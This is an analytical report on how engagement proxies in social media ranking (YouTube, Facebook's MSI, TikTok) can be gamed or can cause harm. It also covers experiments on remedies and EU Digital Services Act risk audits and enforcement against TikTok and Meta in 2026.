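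Clicks still matter because people have to choose a video before they can watch it. *My Video Went Viral. Here's Why*, by the science channel Veritasium, argues that click-through rate had again become the key metric, which made clickable titles and thumbnails essential. This is one creator's hypothesis, but it suggests that the problem YouTube tackled in 2012 had partly returned.

### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

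Facebook's users commented, liked and shared less during 2017. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would favor posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family (Mosseri, *Bringing People Closer Together*, 2018). Internally, it assigned points to these "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports the weights for the first half of 2018.

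| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant, and earned 30 points, if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If ten strangers each posted a five-word insult, the post would earn 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as 90 likes with a multiplier of 1.

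Facebook worked out these weights in just over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. The experiments measured what keeps people posting, which is a growth goal. Many survey respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet reshares earned 5 or 30 points.

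Mark Zuckerberg presented the new ranking as a sacrifice of time spent on Facebook. Facebook (2018) reported a drop of about 50 million hours a day, roughly 5% of the total (WGBH, 2018) or about two minutes per daily user. But this drop came in late 2017, before the company announced the ranking, and resulted from changes such as showing fewer viral videos. Accounts of the ranking's own effect conflict. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that time on the platform fell while the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal note from 2019, described by Metz, time spent looking at the feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on video elsewhere on Facebook, but neither account gives a figure.

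The benefits to users were small. Reports of top satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and the survey of 100,000 people detected no change in well-being. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 document in which the effects on satisfaction with the feed and its relevance were barely significant or not significant. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse.

Meanwhile, publishers and political parties were adapting. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts did best. He cited a list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative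 because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain described similar pressure, and Facebook's researchers heard such complaints from Taiwan and India too. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta, recalls many publishers saying they published things they were "not proud of" because of the company's incentives (Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*).

Most of these reports come from interested parties. BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. But other evidence supports them. An internal analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that other popular publishers had the same problem. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes data from the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on divisive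 topics had become more prominent. No study compares the same publishers with and without the change. The survey of 100,000 couldn't fill this gap, because the holdout group's feeds drew on the same angrier posts.

Facebook was also slow to correct the metric when doing so might reduce engagement. Its staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares as people passed them on. In early tests, removing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but according to an internal memo he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI in the name of well-being, but was now treating a material loss of MSI as a reason to reject a fix. Its ranking team had already concluded in early 2019 that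 optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase the number of sessions.

### Surveys, bridging scores and language models

The same test applies to the metrics that platforms and researchers now propose. The table lists the most likely failures.

| Metric | Errors the ranking could exploit | How creators could adapt | What the company can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survey answers | Items whose predicted rating is far too high | Cultivate fans who rate everything highly | The question, such as one that predicts return visits |
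| Bridging scores | Bland posts, or false claims both sides believe | Feign agreement, or organize raters | Which divisions between people count |
| Language-model ratings | Posts that have the style of quality without the substance | Rewrite a post until it scores well | The instructions given to the model |

Creators can adapt most easily to language-model ratings. A creator with access to a similar model could generate a hundred versions of a post and publish the one it rates highest, which is best-of-n sampling by the person being scored. The company also has the most freedom to adjust these ratings, because it can test new instructions in minutes without asking any users.

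Bergen and Shaw reported in 2019 that software could find every video about the moon landing but could not reliably identify the ones that denied it happened. Language models remove this obstacle, which leaves fewer errors to exploit, but creators can still tailor their content to the rater.

People organize to influence bridging scores on Community Notes. There seems to be no published field test of whether creators learn to game bridging scores or language-model ratings in feeds.

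### When an objective leaves something out

A metric can also fail when it measures everything it includes perfectly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. One of their examples is a recommender whose designer values ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D) equally:

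true value = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The limit represents users' finite attention. The system maximizes only A + B, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table tracks the system from a hypothetical starting point.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
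| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, but the last 0.14 points of the proxy cost 1.86 points of true value. Here the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. The theorem says that true value will fall to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. It assumes that

- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and each uses up limited resources
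- moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, for example because each attribute brings less benefit, relative to its cost, the more of it there is
- the objective never changes, and the system optimizes it as far as possible

Companies meet the last assumption only partly, since they revise their metrics and stop well short of the maximum. The theorem also doesn't specify where the peak lies, so it can't show that a particular feed has passed it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem's source among works that discuss limiting optimization as a safeguard.

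*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for something useful only as a means can lead a system to pursue the means and never reach the goal. Comments are arguably a means to friendship, and MSI gave points for the comments themselves.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can help. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitably built proxy can rise only when true value does. Alternatively, the designer can keep updating the objective to cover the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, these are A and B until all four attributes reach 5, and then the designer should stop. Updating works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. The designer must also know what well-being is worth at each step, and well-being was left out of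 the proxy because it is hard to measure.

### What makes a metric harder to game

**Random sampling** limits the influence of organized groups. Suppose 10,000 ordinary viewers and 1,000 campaigners watch a video. If every campaigner presses "dislike" and 1% of the ordinary viewers do, campaigners account for 91% of the dislikes. If the platform instead surveys randomly chosen viewers and both groups respond at the same rate, campaigners supply 9% of the answers. If campaigners are ten times as likely to respond, their share rises to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues list this resistance to organized groups among the advantages of surveys. But Bergen and Shaw describe coordinated negative survey responses on YouTube. Sampling a video's viewers also can't correct for an audience made up of fans. The case for sampling rests on sound statistics and practitioners' experience, but no published study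 has tested it against real campaigns.

Some evidence supports using **approval that is hard to fake**. In Community Notes, faking support for a note is harder than suppressing one. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users identified low-quality sources, and that using them improved answers to questions such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%. This shows that the signal was informative, but not that it would stay informative if people tried to game it. Requiring effort isn't enough on its own. MSI gave more points for a five-word comment than for a like, but people also willingly write comments to insult each other.

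**Constraints** stop a change that raises engagement from shipping if quality falls below a set level, whereas in a weighted sum, enough predicted comments can make up for any shortfall in quality. This resembles the proof about holding omitted attributes constant, but it protects only what the company measures. YouTube has a similar target of keeping views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. The 70% drop shows that demotion can change such a metric, but no published experiment compares constraints with weights. It also matters which metric is constrained, since Zuckerberg's condition protected MSI from a change that improved quality.

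**Regular recalibration** means checking whether a metric still tracks the outcome it stands for and changing it if it doesn't. This remedy has the most support, both from the proof about updated objectives and from experiments in which retraining reward models slowed overoptimization. YouTube's check against held-back survey answers is a limited version, because it tests whether the model predicts ratings, not whether high ratings still indicate a benefit. Recalibration depends on the company acting on the results. Facebook's surveys showed falling feed quality in the summer of 2018, but the "angry" reaction still earned points until about October 2020. Staff had considered giving it 0 or 0.5 points and consulted the communications team about which was more "externally defendable".

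## What the remedies cost in use, revenue and growth

Zuckerberg would accept a fix to MSI only if it cost little MSI. Other companies judge remedies in a similar way, so a remedy's cost often decides whether it ships. An app's advertising revenue is

revenue = number of users × hours per user × revenue per hour

and a remedy can lower all three. A short A/B test easily detects a drop in current use, because people who like the feed less close the app sooner. Revenue can also fall by more than use does, as when Instagram hid like counts and people clicked on fewer ads. The number of users changes slowly, so a short test mostly misses it. If a remedy makes people stay with the app for longer, it may pay for itself.

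### How a loss of use can turn into a gain

Investors follow the number of users closely. Cunningham notes that most publicly traded platforms report only one non-financial metric each quarter, their active users. Small gains in retention also matter. If 95.0% of users stay from one month to the next, the average user stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months. If 95.1% stay, the average is 1/0.049 = 20.4 months, which is 2% longer. A company can therefore give up 1% of each user's monthly activity for that improvement and still get more total activity from the average user.

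It has to wait for the gain, though. For a fixed group of users, total use after t months, relative to what it would have been without the change, is

0.99 × (0.951 / 0.950)ᵗ

| Time since the change | Remaining users | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +0.05% | −0.95% |
| 6 months | +0.63% | −0.37% |
| 10 months | +1.06% | +0.05% |
| 24 months | +2.56% | +1.53% |

Monthly use passes the old level in the tenth month, and it takes about two years to make up for the use lost before then. If the app also gains new users at a rate that would have kept its user numbers steady without the change, monthly use passes the old level only in the fourteenth month and settles about 1% above it.

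A team that decides after two weeks would see a loss of almost 1% and reject the change. It could not rely on early retention data either. Even after a month, it would need about 750,000 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Ravi Iyer, the former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that a change that hurts their current metrics will be good in two years.

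### Hiding toxic posts

The example assumes that the change improves retention. Demoting clickbait often does, but removing hostile content may not. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on desktop computers. After two weeks of observation, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid text when software predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed about 7% of the content the group would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

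| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | No significant change | −6.8% |
| Posts and comments consumed | −23% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Ads seen | −27% | −6% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

The researchers estimated the lost revenue at $440 for the whole sample, or about 60 cents per person, at 2022 advertising prices. Participants spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms combined and 1.8 more minutes on 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so competitors seem to have picked up most of the lost time.

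The effect on Facebook is surprisingly large. Participants went through four or five fewer items for every item the extension hid. Cunningham found an earlier version's results odd for a similar reason and suspected that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. The 2025 version reports that 10.6% dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups. The small effect on Twitter is easier to believe, because Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in time spent when they moved hostile posts down on X. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook but increased it on X.

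People can use a platform less without losing something they valued. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again, which suggests they clicked on something they would rather have avoided. Posts that were merely profane had no such effect.

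But hiding toxic posts may not make users feel better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a similar six-week experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit in 2024 and 2025. Among the 664 people they analyzed, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse in the group with toxic posts hidden, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so the result doesn't seem to come from simply removing posts. The researchers estimate the harm at about $158 per person.

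Filtering toxic posts raised loneliness by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers suspect that it left people feeling cut off from what others were discussing. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. The researchers suggest labeling toxic posts instead of hiding them, or moderating peers more lightly than influencers and institutions.

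This finding needs replication. The main analysis included fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropout was similar in both groups. The loneliness questions were also added too late for the first wave's main survey. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on well-being from rankings that moved or replaced posts. Still, the two toxicity experiments together suggest that readers use the platform less and may feel worse, while much of the benefit goes to other people, who receive fewer toxic replies.

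### Showing fewer ads

Google has reported a clearer case of a remedy recovering the revenue it gave up. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones. An ordinary test can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of having more ads on the page, so the team showed one group more ads than another for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from learning. To track the learning as it happened, the team also compared the long-term group with users newly assigned each day to the same ads.

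Fewer ads can bring in as much money if users become more likely to click on them. Suppose, for example, that a page of search results has two good ads, each clicked 3% of the time, and two poor ones, each clicked 1% of the time. The page averages 0.08 clicks. Removing the poor ads cuts that to 0.06, so revenue immediately falls by a quarter. If users then learn that the ads are worth looking at and become a third more likely to click, the page returns to 0.08 clicks with half as many ads.

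Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for users and the business, but give no revenue figure. Google also built a model that predicted users' long-run response from ad quality. In 2011, the company changed its ad auction to put more weight on users' satisfaction after a click.

Showing fewer ads in a social media feed doesn't seem to increase use enough to make up for the lost revenue. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, reduced the ads people saw by 82%. Time on Facebook rose by only 6%, and the effect on engagement remained small over 19 weeks. They also cite a nine-year experiment at Facebook, which used a holdout group in the company's testing system, according to Collis in *The Consumer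 Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. In that experiment, time rose by about 0.09% for every 1% reduction in ads. At that rate, halving the ads shown per hour would increase time by about 5%, so people would see about half as many ads, and Facebook would lose revenue unless ad prices nearly doubled.

The results from Google and Facebook are compatible because Google's gain came from people's willingness to click, whereas the Facebook experiments measured how long people stayed. Relevance also mattered on Facebook, where active time eventually fell by 13% when the researchers replaced people's ads with ones meant for other users. Better ads can therefore help both companies, but only Google has evidence that showing far fewer ads costs nothing.

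### Fixes that companies rejected or weakened

George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, testified in court in August 2026 that only about two in 1,000 teenagers used the app's tools against excessive use, including the "take a break" prompt. His team wanted to turn the prompt on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

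According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, Volichenko described a fear of large declines that several levels of managers would have to explain to their superiors. TikTok's default 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by only about 1.4%, but companies ship changes that raise use by a few hundredths of a percent, so a team could easily see a 1.4% loss as a disaster. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in court to the focus on one feature among many. Instagram made its prompt a default in 2024.

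Facebook adopted another fix only after weakening it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a model that predicted which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. Users saw less objectionable content, and an internal summary quoted in the article called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that users opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable content in users' feeds than the first version had, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

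Fear of losing users also affected decisions outside the feed. In 2020, Meta's growth team estimated that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose the company 1.5 million users, according to a plaintiffs' court brief summarized by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025). Meta shelved the plan, although it would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, according to the same brief, cited in After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*. In 2021, Meta introduced a version limited to new users under 16. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the company presents that change as one of many protections it has added.

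These cases come from leaks and lawsuits, which are more likely to reveal bad decisions than good ones. They also don't show whether the rejected fixes would have hurt the company in the long run. Facebook's sessions might have recovered, as YouTube's watch time did after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Or the "bad for the world" posts may have been a reason people kept coming back, in which case the drop in sessions would have lasted.

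Rejecting a fix can be expensive too. In August 2026, Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Platformer reports a separate settlement of about $1 billion with Texas. A remedy that reduced Meta's total revenue by 1% would cost about $2 billion a year, so the two settlements equal about nine years of that loss. No single fix would have prevented the lawsuits, but legal risk can make adopting a remedy cheaper than rejecting it.

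### Where profit and welfare agree

One view is that what is good for users is mostly good for the company in the long run. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that companies often fail to act because they don't know that quality improves retention. Quality also affects who supplies the content. Cunningham thinks Facebook drove away good creators, partly by letting copied posts spread, and could not easily win them back with money. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models a similar feedback loop, in which heavy advertising drives away the users who care most about quality, the content gets worse, and more people leave.

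The opposing view is that some profitable use is compulsive, so reducing it helps users and hurts the company. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that return visits can't settle the question. The loss could also be much larger than in the break-even example. If a remedy eliminated the 31% of social media use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems, monthly retention would have to rise from 95.0% to about 96.5% to keep total use unchanged in the long run. That increase is about fifteen times the one in the example.

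Both views are right about different remedies. There is good evidence that the interests of users and companies agree in the long run for remedies that remove disappointing content, such as demoting clickbait, sending fewer irrelevant notifications and improving the quality of ads. Survey-based ranking probably belongs in this group, since use rose slightly in the published tests. To adopt these remedies, a company mainly needs longer experiments and managers who will wait for the results. Time limits, default breaks and the removal of hostile posts that people can't resist reading are more likely to reduce use permanently. Companies do give up some profit to protect users. According to Cunningham, platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, partly out of a sense of duty and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators. But the loss of use gives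 them a reason to stop well short of what would be best for users.

### Competing for the same hour

Competition can make the conflict worse. In the *Addictive Platforms* (2022) model, a more addictive service is less worth joining but harder to put down. When attention is scarce, adding competitors can make services more addictive, because each tries to take time from the others.

Suppose two apps each get 30 minutes of a user's day. If only one makes its feed more addictive, it takes 10 minutes from the other, but 5% of users get fed up and quit both. If both do it, neither gains time from the other and 10% of users quit. The table shows the first app's average minutes per original user.

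| First app's feed | Rival's feed is mild | Rival's feed is addictive |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 19 |
| Addictive | 38 | 27 |

Each app gets more minutes with an addictive feed, whatever its rival does, so both choose one and end up with 27 minutes each instead of 30. A company that owned both apps would keep their feeds mild, because it would get 60 minutes in total instead of 54.

Other models give less gloomy results. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) finds that competition between platforms that learn from users' data can help or harm those users. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a rival's switch to addictive content can lead a platform to show fewer ads. There is little direct evidence about how much rivalry affects ranking decisions, but users in the toxicity experiment spent extra time on other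 sites, which suggests that companies have some reason to worry.

If companies fear their rivals, they will more easily accept a remedy that applies to all of them. *Addictive Platforms* finds that limiting use or letting platforms charge for access can make services less addictive. In the example, a limit of 30 minutes per app would remove the reason to make a feed addictive, because an addictive feed could gain no extra time and would only drive people away. If the limit covered only one app, the other could still increase its use from 30 minutes to 38 by making its feed more addictive. The two-hour cap in Meta's settlement has this weakness because it covers only Meta's own apps.

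## Risk audits and researcher data access in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies the same rules to all of the largest platforms, so a company that complies doesn't lose users to a rival that is free to ignore them. The Act requires platforms to disclose how their ranking works, look for harm it may cause, reduce that harm and let outsiders check, but it doesn't specify what they should optimize.

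The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties itself. It added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI assistants.

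### Six duties

| Duty | What a very large platform must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking parameters (Article 27) | State the main criteria behind its recommendations and why some matter more than others | Everyone |
| Feed without profiling (Article 38) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user | Users |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess each year how its design contributes to systemic risks, and reduce them | The Commission, then the public |
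| Audit (Article 37) | Pay an independent firm to check its compliance each year | The Commission, then the public |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Approved researchers |
| Published reports (Article 42) | Publish the risk and audit reports, minus confidential parts | Everyone |

Article 27 requires platforms to disclose their criteria but not the exact weights. A platform might comply by stating that it considers likes and comments, and that comments matter more because they start conversations. Readers could not tell from that statement whether the guide or the quarrel comes first in the earlier two-post example, because the order depends on the exact weights. X goes well beyond this duty by publishing weights. Regulators can demand a fuller explanation of an algorithm than the public gets.

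Profiling means using personal data automatically to predict someone's interests or behavior. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally, avoid nudging users toward the profiled feed, and stop collecting data for profiling while the other feed is on.

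A feed without profiling can still be optimized for engagement. A platform can rank today's posts in Germany by their total number of comments without knowing anything about the reader, and a quarrel would rank high in that feed. Few people would use the option if its uptake resembles that of Twitter's chronological feed.

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks affects ranking most directly. These risks include harm to elections, to minors and to people's "physical and mental well-being", and the Act lists changing recommender systems as one way to reduce them. In principle, a platform whose feed promotes harmful material because that material holds people's attention has to recognize this and change the feed. But the platform writes the assessment itself and hires and pays the auditor.

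### What the risk reports leave out

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok wrote at length about "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated videos on one theme, but did not disclose whether its remedy works. Isola (2026) examined this account in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok acknowledges that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repetition can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules.

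TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, writing only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It also groups concentrated content, long sessions and social comparison within one broad category, which it rates as medium-high risk before safeguards and medium after them.

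To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether it works. The company reports how many people used the tools that users control, but not what effect those tools had.

A more informative report would give the result of an experiment. It might show, for example, that 8% of teenagers' sessions contain at least five weight-loss videos without dispersion and 6% with it, meaning that the safeguard prevents a quarter of these sessions. TikTok could have produced such figures for at least one safeguard, which it tested with a holdout group in 2021.

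The 2026 risk reports began to appear late in the year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, built a searchable library of them and found four recurring topics in the filings of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Companies give plenty of numbers about their activity, such as the 75.7 million videos TikTok labeled as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents don't address whether companies keep users safe. No published risk report seems to include the weights in a platform's value function or the results of its ranking experiments, though a keyword search could miss such a disclosure.

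Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses, so a negative audit doesn't force a company to change. Repeated assessments don't force change either. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk stayed largely the same through its first four annual reports.

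### A data request from application to data

Researchers could supply the missing evidence if they could see data that platforms don't publish. Article 40(4) gives them a right to ask for it. A delegated act, which is a Commission regulation that fills in the details of a law, has set out the procedure since October 29, 2025.

Suppose a psychologist at a university in Vienna wants to know whether TikTok's dispersion models reduce runs of weight-loss videos. The request would go through these steps:

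1. She works out what data TikTok is likely to hold, such as the themes of successive recommendations and the results of tests with dispersion turned off. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data to help with this.
2. She shows that her university is a research institution, that she has no commercial interest, that the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU, and that she can't get the data elsewhere. She also needs a data management plan, a data protection assessment and strong security.
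3. She applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act. Austria's coordinator can help with the application and assess it, but Ireland's decides, because TikTok has its EU base there.
4. The Irish coordinator examines the application, usually over several rounds of questions. If it approves, it sends TikTok a formal request that specifies the data and the conditions of access.
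5. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
6. TikTok provides the data under the agreed security conditions. The psychologist analyzes it and must publish her results free of charge.

To compare TikTok with Instagram, she would have to file a second application.

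By mid-September 2026, ten and a half months after the procedure took effect, coordinators had not approved a single request for non-public data, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes the keynote in which she reported this. Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial, which means researchers have to guess what to ask for.

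Researchers may also have to argue about what counts as data. According to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and companies prefer to read it as predefined sets of aggregated, anonymized numbers. Researchers have asked for much more, including data from the A/B tests that platforms run constantly. For the remedies discussed so far, those tests would be more useful than almost any other data, because they show what a company learned about a ranking change and what it decided to do.

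Giving researchers access to platform data carries risks. A record of everything someone watched can reveal an illness or a political opinion, and a detailed account of a ranking system could help people manipulate it. Platforms told the Commission that researchers might be careless with such data. Weller's summary includes the reply that the same platforms sell data to paying customers. The security requirements in the second step address much of this worry, but they exclude researchers whose universities can't meet them.

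A separate provision, Article 40(12), covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. Researchers apply directly to the platform. Some have obtained data, but Weller reported that many applications had failed or were still pending, and that each platform handles them differently. Public data can show which posts spread widely, but not what the ranking system predicted about them or which alternatives users never saw.

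In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision under the Act, partly because X had obstructed access to public data. On July 16, 2026, it accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and data access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

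### Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission can investigate a platform without waiting for researchers. If it suspects a breach, it issues preliminary findings, which are formal accusations. The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, or offer binding commitments to settle the case. Otherwise, the Commission may adopt a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in court.

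In 2026, the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about feed design. None seems to have led to a final decision by early December.

| Date | Service | Subject | Main changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable features such as infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
| July 10 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default |
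| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

In February 2026, almost two years after opening its investigation, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also found TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the time limits and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches* adds that the screen-time breaks the Commission has in mind would also apply at night.

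TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to fight them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The July case against Meta is similar and concerns features around the ranking more than the ranking itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, reports that the Commission accused the company of putting users' brains into "autopilot mode". Meta could be fined up to $12 billion. Two weeks later, TikTok received separate findings about the safety of minors' accounts.

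The November findings are the most relevant to proxy optimization because they concern what TikTok's ranking rewards. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, to build the case, regulators obtained internal documents and data and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design.

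The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", so moderators would have no reason to remove any one of them. The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds in a row, which only a change to the recommendations can prevent. The Commission found that dispersion doesn't work well enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the effect of tapping "not interested" wears off. According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), it also found that TikTok prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

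TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it means that outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because only TikTok and the officials can examine the evidence in detail.

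Two later steps against Meta don't concern ranking. On November 30, the Commission made the company's commitments on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions legally binding. On December 3, it issued the preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

### A feed that ignores viewing time

An invented example shows what the November demands could change. Suppose TikTok ranked videos by

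score = share watched − 2 × pNotInterested

where both terms are predictions for one user. The user tends to watch weight-loss videos almost to the end but sometimes asks to see fewer of them. For the next such video, the predicted share watched is 0.9 and the probability of a "not interested" tap is 0.15. For a cooking video, the numbers are 0.5 and 0.02.

| Ranking rule | Weight-loss video | Cooking video | First in the feed |
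|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 0.60 | 0.46 | Weight loss |
| Without viewing time | −0.30 | −0.04 | Cooking |
| With viewing time, but a weight of 4 on "not interested" | 0.30 | 0.42 | Cooking |

Removing viewing time would reverse the order of this pair, and so would giving the user's explicit request, "not interested", any weight above about 3.1. The Commission wants both changes, but the first may not be needed if the second is large enough.

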